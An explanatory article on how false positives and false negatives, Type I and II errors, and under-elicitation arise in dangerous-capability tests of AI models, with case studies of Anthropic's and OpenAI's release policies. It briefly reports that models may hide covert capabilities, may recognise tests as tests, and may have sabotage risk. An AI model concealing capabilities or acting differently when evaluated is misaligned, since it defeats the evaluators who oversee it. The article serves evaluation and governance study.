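# What "false positive" and "false negative" mean in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

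## How one wrong result can carry two opposite names

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Companies that build the most advanced models run such tests before release, and governments and outside evaluators also run some. The tests usually cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

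Evaluators may ask the model a bank of expert questions, have it attack a mock company network, or give it to volunteers and compare their results with those of volunteers who have only the internet. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's primer for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a study of this last kind, in which nonexperts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But in a separate trial, where 153 participants did multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they finished. Musheno considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. By that standard, it matters a good deal whether the constraint is writing the protocol or carrying it out.

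To act on a test result, a company needs a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a legal rule requires stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares several companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that can run whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. No test measures that ability directly, so the evaluator picks tasks that stand in for it and decides what score would count as reaching the threshold.

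If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards (filters on what the model will answer, limits on who may use it, tighter security) or holds the model back. If the model falls short, the company can release it with ordinary protections. A finding that the model falls short is called a rule-out. Companies can also add safeguards when they are unsure. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

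Such a result can be wrong in two ways. The test may place a model below a threshold that the model actually meets, an error called a missed capability from here on, or it may place a model at or above a threshold that the model doesn't meet, which is a false alarm. Whether a result is an error depends on the threshold used. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same ability can meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, which depends on added expected harm. An alarm could therefore be correct under OpenAI's policy and false under Google DeepMind's.

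Missed capabilities are hard to exclude because a model's success on a test shows that it has a capability, but its failure may only mean that the test did not bring the capability out. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of GPT-4, which at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft but played it well once researchers had built suitable software around the model. Getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Too little of it is under-elicitation, and the test then understates what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It describes most AI risk evaluations as "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks", although engineers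 normally call a risk estimate conservative when it errs on the high side. The meanings of "positive" and "negative" can be reversed in the same way.

### One hundred models

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models against a single threshold. Ten have the capability and 90 do not. In practice, evaluators run the test because they don't know which models have it. The test flags 8 of the 10 models that have the capability and 9 of the 90 that lack it.

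| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the capability | 8 correct alarms | 2 missed capabilities | 10 |
| Model lacks the capability | 9 false alarms | 81 correct clearances | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The entries in this table can be called positive or negative only after someone chooses the positive class, which is the condition the test is supposed to detect. A positive result then indicates that the condition is present, and a false positive indicates this when the condition is absent.

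Writers on AI evaluations usually treat danger as the positive result, as doctors do with disease. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines false negatives as cases where dangerous capabilities exist but go undetected, and false positives as cases where evaluators overestimate them. CeSIA likewise uses "false negatives" for the errors that could have severe consequences. By this usage, the test above produced 2 false negatives and 9 false positives.

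But the same results get the opposite names if one thinks of the test as an inspection that a model passes. The condition to detect is then safety, and a pass is the positive result. The 2 missed capabilities become false positives, because those models passed and should not have, and the 9 false alarms become false negatives.

Swapping the positive and negative labels also changes the summary statistics. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of actual positives that the test finds. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the test labels positive.

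| | Danger is positive | Safety is positive |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 9 false alarms | 2 missed capabilities |
| False negatives | 2 missed capabilities | 9 false alarms |
| Recall | 8 of 10 (80%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Precision | 8 of 17 (47%) | 81 of 83 (98%) |
| False positive rate | 9 of 90 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

A developer could truthfully publish either column, and the right-hand one looks much better. A misunderstanding would do the most harm in the bottom row. If a document treats danger as positive and reports "false positive rate: 10%", a reader who takes "positive" to mean that a model passed will believe that the test lets through one dangerous model in ten, when it lets through two in ten.

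Even when everyone agrees on the positive class, people can misread the false positive rate. With danger as positive, a rate of 10% means that the test flags 10% of harmless models, not that 10% of its alarms are false. Here nine of the 17 alarms are false, or 53%, because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones nine to one. *Evaluating the relative seriousness of type I versus type II errors* (Wuensch, 1994) reprints an email discussion in which Michael Smithson describes a larger example he gave his students. He imagined Australia testing all 17 million of its people for HIV, with 50,000 infected and an error rate of 1% in each direction. The test would miss 500 infected people and wrongly flag 169,500 uninfected ones, so fewer than a quarter of the positive results would be right.

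The mix of cases also matters in the other direction, because models improve and more of them may come to have a dangerous capability. If 50 of the 100 models have it, the same test flags 40 of them, misses 10, and clears 45 of the 50 harmless ones. Recall is still 80% with danger as positive and 90% with safety as positive. But only 45 of the 55 clearances are correct, or 82%, down from 98%. A developer who keeps quoting the 98% figure will overstate how often a clearance is right.

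### The claim that stands by default

Statisticians also classify errors as Type I or Type II, depending on which claim they choose as the null hypothesis. This is the claim they keep unless the data are strong enough to reject it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Banerjee, Chitnis and colleagues (2009), in *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors*, compare the researcher to a judge who presumes innocence. Convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to a Type I error, and acquitting a criminal to a Type II error. They follow the common convention of calling Type I errors false positives and Type II errors false negatives.

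Whether a falsely reassuring result is a Type I or a Type II error depends on the null hypothesis. Wuensch shows this with an imaginary drug that is meant to lower blood pressure but is suspected of causing cancer. A mistake in either its safety trial or its effectiveness trial can help put a bad drug on the market. The safety trial's null hypothesis is that the drug does not raise the tumour rate, so declaring a carcinogenic drug safe is a Type II error. The effectiveness trial's null hypothesis is that the drug does not lower blood pressure, so declaring a useless drug effective is a Type I error.

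The same holds for either of the two models that the test missed. If the evaluator started by assuming that the model lacks the capability, clearing it was a Type II error. If the evaluator was instead trying to show that the capability is absent, and so started by assuming that the model has it and demanded evidence against that, the same clearance was a Type I error. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also be ambiguous. StatsRef's *Types of error*, a page in a statistics handbook, describes a Type I error as a false negative with respect to the null hypothesis, obtained through a false positive measurement. Both labels are defensible, because the researcher has wrongly denied the null hypothesis by wrongly detecting an effect.

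Neyman (1957), who helped invent the terminology, explained in *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation* that the statistician defines the hypothesis under test so that the error of the first kind (Type I) is the more important one to avoid. By this rule, an evaluator who most fears missing a capability would start by presuming that the capability is there. Medical research mostly starts from "no difference", and *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives its customary limits as a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 20% chance of a Type II error. Someone who applied those habits to AI models, with "no capability" as the null hypothesis, would accept a risk of missing a capability four times as high as the risk of a false alarm, perhaps without having decided to.

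Failing to reject a null hypothesis can also mean very little. Neyman considered an experiment with 15 repetitions and a Type I error limit of roughly 1%. It had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a treatment that succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless one. He would treat a failure to detect an effect as support for the null hypothesis only if the experiment had a large chance, say 95% or more, of detecting an appreciable effect. How to interpret the laboratory trial with 153 participants likewise depends on how big a difference it could have detected.

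Under-elicitation is neither a Type I nor a Type II error as Banerjee and colleagues use the terms. They reserve those names for errors that arise by chance, when a sample happens not to resemble the population. They exclude errors from bias, including bias in the measuring instrument. Such errors are troublesome because they are hard to detect and usually impossible to quantify. A weak prompt is a biased instrument. An evaluator who runs it on ten times as many tasks will estimate more precisely what the model does under that prompt, but will still miss the capability. A stated Type II error rate of 20% therefore leaves out what may be the largest source of missed capabilities.

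### What the evaluator is judging

In evaluations, people also use the same two terms for judgements about things smaller than a whole model. A grader, human or automatic, decides whether an answer is correct or a task is complete. If "correct" is the positive class, a false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. A filter on a released model classifies users' requests as dangerous or harmless, and its false positive is a harmless request that it blocks. Blocking that request inconveniences the user but is no evidence about whether the model has a dangerous capability.

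Errors in grading solutions can lead to errors in judging models, but not at the same rate. For example, a model might solve 16 of 20 tasks on a test with a threshold of 15 correct solutions. A grader who wrongly fails one correct solution in ten will credit the model with about 14, so two false negatives about solutions cause the test to miss the model's capability. If a model solves all 20 tasks, the same grader would typically not change the verdict. Readers therefore can't interpret "a false negative rate of 10%" without knowing whether it counts solutions or models.

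The terms can even describe a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses where to set the threshold at which a developer must undergo an outside audit. It uses "false positives" for audits too burdensome for the real risk, and "false negatives" for dangerous systems or companies that escape adequate scrutiny. "Positive" still indicates danger, as it does for Charnock and colleagues, but a developer could be a false negative in this sense even if no test of its models had given a wrong result.

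### Why the two errors cost different amounts

A false alarm wastes money and time because the company builds safeguards it did not need, the release slips, and some legitimate users lose access to something useful. Much of this is recoverable, since further testing can show that the alarm was false. If the tests miss a capability, the company may release a dangerous model with ordinary protections, and the harm can fall on people who never used it. If the company has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, others can copy the model and remove its safety features, and the company cannot recall it. That is the argument for tolerating several false alarms to avoid one missed capability, and Google DeepMind, for one, sets its alarms to go off early. The argument has limits. Wuensch observes that a patient whom no existing drug helps may fear the wrongful rejection of a new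 one more than its side effects, and that a shareholder in the drug company will fear that rejection for other reasons. An AI developer is in something like the shareholder's position, because it bears most of the losses from false alarms itself but shares the harm from a missed capability with everybody else. The developer usually also decides how much risk to accept, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking that decision before release.

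## Anthropic: a model that "passes" may be safe or dangerous

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own release decisions, in September 2023 and has since revised it eight times. The policy is voluntary, but such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

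Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used "false negative" and "false positive" for errors in capability tests, with a positive result meaning danger. Neither term appears in version 2.2 (2025), which was in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, or in version 3.4 (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the latest on December 2, 2026. Anthropic continued to write about both errors in other words.

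### False negatives and false positives in version 1.0

Anthropic built the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its best model at the time, belonged at ASL-2. A model would belong at ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it lacked the safeguards for a model's level.

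The false negatives that Anthropic warned of come from refusals. Companies train commercial models to decline harmful requests. If an evaluator asks such a model for help with a pathogen and it declines, the evaluator may record a failure even though the model could have helped. Anthropic did not want to count that failure as reassuring, because someone might steal the model. It thought a thief could almost certainly remove the refusals with further training, at less than 1% of the original training cost. For its autonomy tests, it therefore wanted a version of the model trained to be as helpful as possible. Refusals bias the test systematically, so asking the same question again would not have corrected the error.

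Anthropic mentions false positives in an appendix on the autonomy tests. It listed five placeholder tasks, each expected to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal users' access keys, writing a worm that spreads to undefended machines, and adding an administration page to Flask, a common tool for building websites. Anthropic said it would sharpen the tasks to target its main concerns "while avoiding false positives". The Flask task could produce a false positive because a model may have the ordinary programming skill needed to add a web page without being able to survive on its own. A model might also solve a task by remembering the solution from its training data, and Anthropic planned to replace any task where it found this.

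A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy if it passed at least half the tasks (three of the five). Anthropic accepted one success in ten because it expected that developers could easily improve such a model. The rule makes alarms more likely, but chance can still produce a miss. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts, each independent of the others, has a 35% chance of failing a given task ten times in a row (0.9 to the tenth power). If it is equally good at all five tasks, it will pass fewer than three of them in about 23% of test runs. More tries would shrink that figure but would not help with a fault in the software around the model, so Anthropic also wanted a person to read the transcripts and work out why the model had failed.

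Version 1.0 also let evaluators start with a simple multiple-choice test and go on to a thorough one only if the model did well. This saves effort, but if the simple test misses a dangerous capability, nobody runs the thorough test that might have caught it.

### Two ways to pass

Under the ten-tries rule, a model that passes can do something worrying, but elsewhere in the same document, passing means that a model was judged safe. For example, Anthropic promised that its business partners would keep their existing models during any pause in training, since those models would "have previously passed safety evaluations". The later versions also use the word in both senses.

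| Version | What passes | What passing means |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A model, on a task that it completes at least once in ten tries | The model has a worrying skill |
| 1.0 | A released model that turns out to be able to "pass the evaluations" | The earlier tests understated what it can do |
| 1.0 | Existing models that have "passed safety evaluations" | Partners may go on using them |
| 1.0 | A planned release, if expert attackers fail to get dangerous help from it | The safeguards hold |
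| 2.2 | A competitor that may "imminently pass" a capability threshold | Danger is near |
| 2.2 | A release under expert attack, which may be unable to pass if the model's weights are public | The safeguards hold |
| 3.4 | A developer's models, when they have passed a risk threshold | Stronger safeguards are due |

The confusion comes partly from ordinary English, in which passing an exam means doing well in it but passing a milestone means going beyond it. Dangerous-capability tests add to the confusion because a high score is a sign of danger. Context makes the meaning clear in every row of the table, though one sentence in version 1.0 is easy to misread. Anthropic expected to train models "that just barely pass the test" for a level and then to pause. A reader who takes "pass" to mean approval won't see why the company would pause at that point.

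"False positive" doesn't have this problem in version 1.0, because Anthropic defined evaluations as tests that detect dangerous capabilities. "False pass" would, because it could mean either of two opposite errors. Under the ten-tries rule, a false pass credits a model with a skill it lacks, which makes a false alarm more likely. In a safety evaluation, it means the evaluators have missed a capability.

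### What followed an alarm, and what followed a miss

Anthropic set its 1.0 tests to go off at capabilities somewhat below those that worried it. If a test went off and the security measures for the next level were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause training and investigate whether the alarm was correct.

The investigation might find the test "overly conservative", meaning that it was triggered while the model was still far from the next level. Anthropic would then have to write new evaluations and amend the policy, with its board's approval, before it resumed training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already gone beyond it, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief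 executive would consider deleting them.

A separate rule covered missed capabilities. If Anthropic learned that it had under-elicited a model already on sale, and that the model could pass the evaluations, it would stop selling the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Existing customers would mostly keep their access. In an emergency, Anthropic would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them, then follow up with a detailed review and a policy change.

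So a false alarm could halt training until the board had approved new rules, while a miss discovered late would in most cases halt only new sales. Given the harm each error can do, the stricter response seems attached to the wrong one. Anthropic's reason was that it had set its tests to trigger early, so a model that had only just reached the trigger would still be below the level of real concern. The argument works only if the tests do trigger early. The company reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, and in its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that evaluators in one domain had not explicitly designed their tests to provide the promised margin.

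The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it produce several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic judged the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" to be low and began tracking such gaps. The term refers to a weakness in testing, and Anthropic did not report that any model was more dangerous than the tests suggested.

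### From alarms to rule-outs

Version 2.0 (October 2024) dropped tests fixed in advance. Anthropic wrote in its list of changes that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", which describes both errors without calling them false negatives or false positives. The company would now have to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than wait for a test to be triggered.

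Under version 2.2 this begins with a preliminary check. Evaluators ask whether the model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. It counts as such if it represents a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or if six months of improvements in elicitation have accumulated. If neither applies, no further testing is necessary. Otherwise Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, and the showing has four parts:

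- The company maps the likely attackers and their routes to harm, and argues that it has left out no route that carries substantial risk.
- It runs tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that the results don't come from faults in the tests.
- It demonstrates that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model.
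- It forecasts how far further training and better elicitation might raise the scores before the next round.

The third part also addresses the refusal problem. It requires researchers to test versions of the model without safety training, because that training "could obscure these capabilities". Anthropic had used the term "false negative" in 2023 for tests that miss a capability for this reason.

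If Anthropic can't make the showing, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This reverses the presumption in version 1.0, under which a model stayed at its level until a test came back positive. Under version 2.2, a model in full testing moves up unless Anthropic can show that it should stay. In statistical terms, a missed capability is now a Type I error, though Anthropic doesn't use those terms. It also set no limit on how often a showing may be wrong. The new presumption doesn't cover a model that the preliminary check excuses from full testing. That model gets the same verdict as its predecessor, even if that verdict was wrong.

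A third outcome is now possible besides "below the threshold" and "above it". In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw a substantial period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk to its satisfaction. It would then add the safeguards anyway. If such a model later proves harmless, the safeguards were unnecessary, but it is hard to call this a false alarm because Anthropic never concluded that the model was dangerous.

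Moving a threshold can also change which results count as errors. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the autonomous skills it first had in mind would not require ASL-3 safeguards. A model that passed three of the five tasks in 2023 would have correctly set off an alarm under the rules at the time. A year later, Anthropic would have considered those safeguards unnecessary, although neither the model nor the test had changed.

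### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and put Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had released a model at that level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company's previous model did not need the stronger protections, but that the company had started to build them because it expected a coming model might need them. Because much of the work was already done, it was easier to be cautious than it would have been a year earlier.

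The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Evaluators concentrated on biology. According to a summary of the weapons section of Anthropic's *System card*, they measured how much the model helped people work out how to acquire a biological weapon, and had experts probe it for dangerous help. They also gave it long virology tasks and questions about images, and asked it to design DNA that would get past DNA sellers' screening. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave help at the ASL-3 level.

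Anthropic also did not conclude that the model gave such help. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, its announcement of the decision, the company wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. Under its policy, this uncertainty was enough to require the higher standard, which applies until Anthropic has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

Under version 2.2, the final decision was made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who sees that the company carries out the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but neither body had to approve the release. The company also had to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection.

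Anthropic presented the outcome as an open question and did not call it a false positive or any other kind of error. Anthropic (2025) later added a list of corrections to the system card, but the only wrong result in it concerns a set of impossible coding tasks unrelated to weapons. Missing an ASL-3 capability in Opus 4 could hardly have led to its release without ASL-3 safeguards, because Anthropic applied them anyway. If the evaluators did miss something, it more likely affected Anthropic's decisions at the same time to clear Sonnet 4 for release under ASL-2 and to rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4.

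The second of these drew criticism. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that it had now ruled out a standard it had not publicly defined. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The critic is right that Anthropic had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards, and the company's list of changes shows that in March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations. But version 2.2 does say that, in weapons development, a model would need those safeguards if it could make a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists nearly as capable as a world-class state programme. Outsiders could therefore tell roughly what ability Anthropic had ruled out, but not what the company would have done if it had been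 unable to rule that out.

Press coverage of the decision revived the older ambiguity. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold for the advanced protections. Passing this threshold would be bad news, but a hurried reader could easily misread the sentence as saying that the model had failed a safety test. The wording is also firmer than Anthropic's announcement, which left open whether the model was over the threshold.

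By August 2025 the new vocabulary was appearing in the headings of test reports. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the main group of biological tests for the next version of Opus is titled "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". A low score on such a test is a good result and means that the developer passes.

### Harder rule-outs, and version 3

Anthropic handled doubt differently in February 2026, when it assessed whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed the threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Doubt had been enough to move Opus 4 up a level, but Opus 4.6 stayed below the threshold, and Anthropic published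 a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. That report covered part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Still, a clearance based on subjective judgement is hard to prove wrong, so a capability that the assessment missed could easily go unnoticed.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. So it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It also gave up fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of capability. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument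 that its systems will not cause catastrophic harm, though Anthropic admitted that people may differ widely over what counts as a strong argument.

The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company says whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the decision. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

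This makes the consequences of a wrong result less direct. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the weapons threshold. Under version 3.4, a missed capability is one faulty premise in a longer argument about risks and benefits, and Anthropic might have made the same decision without it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes such errors among its limitations. It says that the company's models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and may recognise tests as tests more often than the company thinks.

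### The threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

The clearest comparison with the Opus 4 decision comes from November 2026 and also concerns AI research. Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that it could plausibly attribute largely to automated research. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold.

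Anthropic found this hard to define precisely. In July 2026 it had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it, so that the overall pace of progress stayed the same. It decided that the threshold would not be met. Someone who had read the earlier wording differently would have called that a missed capability.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the question through Anthropic's filings for its share sale. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. This admission of late detection is close to a missed capability, but the company had overlooked its own rate of progress, not the skill of any one model. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold,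 based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Waiting for measured results would also have been risky, because the research behind a trend is finished by the time the trend appears in test scores. Even METR, an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted August report, could say only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July.

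Probably no one could show that the November determination was a false alarm. Even if the doubling never comes and the forecast proves wrong, the determination met the policy's criterion, which is only that Anthropic expects a doubling. Outsiders can't check the forecast either because, as Zinner notes, the company has not disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The consequences were also less definite than they had been for Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

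Anthropic had released Opus 4 under stronger protections. On November 30 it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Eadicicco, the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Since version 3.1, in April 2026, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development or release even where no rule requires it.

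## OpenAI: a second look at alarms but not always at reassuring results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules the company uses to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. The first version appeared in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on its legal duties that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

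Version 2 covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two capability thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

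### High precision and high recall

OpenAI wants tests that give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model has reached a threshold. Both measures require a positive class, and the only condition OpenAI names is having reached the threshold, so danger is the positive class. OpenAI is therefore asking for tests that miss few dangerous models and whose alarms are mostly correct. The framework doesn't use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but a missed capability would be a false negative.

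OpenAI doesn't define "high" or say which quality should take priority when the two conflict, as they usually do. An evaluator who lowers the score that triggers an alarm will catch more dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, finds a similar gap in the rules on safeguards, which don't specify a level of assurance. The critic therefore thinks the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

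In OpenAI's defence, it would struggle to prove that it had met a target. Measuring recall requires models already known to be dangerous, and there are few of them. If a test catches all five dangerous models it is tried on, its true recall could still be as low as 55%, because a test that poor would catch five out of five about one time in twenty. The test would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with the same confidence that its recall is at least 90%. But even if OpenAI can't measure either rate well, it could say how many misses it would tolerate for each false alarm avoided, so that its evaluators know where to set the trigger.

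### What can follow a low score

Before release, OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every model that the framework covers. These are automated tests of skills that stand in for the dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. OpenAI also conducts "deep dives", slower studies such as laboratory trials, expert probing or work by outside evaluators. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and deep dives to make sure that those tests measured the right things.

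The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and OpenAI lists three things it may do next:

- It can determine that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
- If the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and "recommend no further action".
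- It can ask for a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

A low score can therefore end the inquiry. After a high score, the listed choices are to accept the alarm or to investigate it. The group may ask for a deep dive after a low score too, and OpenAI's periodic checks on its automated tests might reveal that one of them tends to miss things. But nothing obliges the group to take a second look at a reassuring result before release. (Nothing obliges it to double-check an alarm either.)

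OpenAI tries to prevent misses earlier, through elicitation. It tests models at their most capable settings, with the best supporting software available and in a version that almost never refuses, but it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. This is in some tension with "no further action", because a model's real capability could be above a threshold even when the lower bound is below it. OpenAI says that it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't say how far below a threshold a model must score.

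A wrong clearance can also carry over to models derived from the one that was cleared. If OpenAI makes a smaller or modified version of a model it has judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have grown significantly.

The first models that OpenAI released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any category. Outsiders also tested the models, according to their system card. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that it would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. However, the evaluator METR cautioned that tests on a finished model support only limited assurances.

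The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee gives final sign-off. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without consulting them, so it can overrule an alarm as well as a clearance. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Two tests in a row

Rechecking only the alarms reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose that each of two tests catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. The evaluator runs the second test only on models that the first one flagged, and treats a model as dangerous only if both tests flag it. If the tests' errors are independent, they both flag a dangerous model 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the share of dangerous models missed rises from 10% to 19%. They both flag a harmless model 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the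 share of harmless models wrongly flagged falls from 20% to 4%.

The evaluator could instead retest the models that the first test cleared, and raise the alarm if either test flags a model. The last column of the table assumes that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous.

| Procedure | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Second tests per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 10% | 20% | 0 |
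| Retest flagged models | 19% | 4% | 27 |
| Retest cleared models | 1% | 36% | 73 |

Retesting the flagged models costs less than retesting the cleared ones, because most models are harmless and the first test clears most of those. Per 100 models, it prevents an average of 14.4 false alarms and adds 0.9 missed capabilities. Ignoring the cost of the second tests, this is worthwhile only if a missed capability is less than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the 100 models are dangerous, the retest prevents 8 false alarms and adds 4.5 misses, and the limit drops from 16 to about 1.8. The same procedure may therefore start to do more harm than good as a company's models improve and more of them become dangerous.

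The 19% figure depends on the errors being independent. If both tests use the same poor supporting software, a dangerous model that gets past one will probably get past the other. In the extreme case, where both tests miss exactly the same models, the miss rate stays at 10% whether flagged or cleared models are retested. Deep dives use different methods from automated tests, which makes shared errors less likely. But the second test can't catch a dangerous model that the first one cleared unless it is also run on cleared models.

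An evaluator can offset the extra misses by making the first test more sensitive. If the first test catches 99% of dangerous models but wrongly flags half of the harmless ones, and the second test is unchanged, the two together miss 10.9% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. OpenAI's indicative thresholds may work like this, since they mark scores at which a model only "may have" reached a real threshold. A deep dive also doesn't automatically cancel an alarm, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers both results together and can uphold an alarm that the deep dive didn't confirm.

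### Treating a model as High

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. In its system card for GPT-5, released the next month, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat that model's reasoning version as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents.

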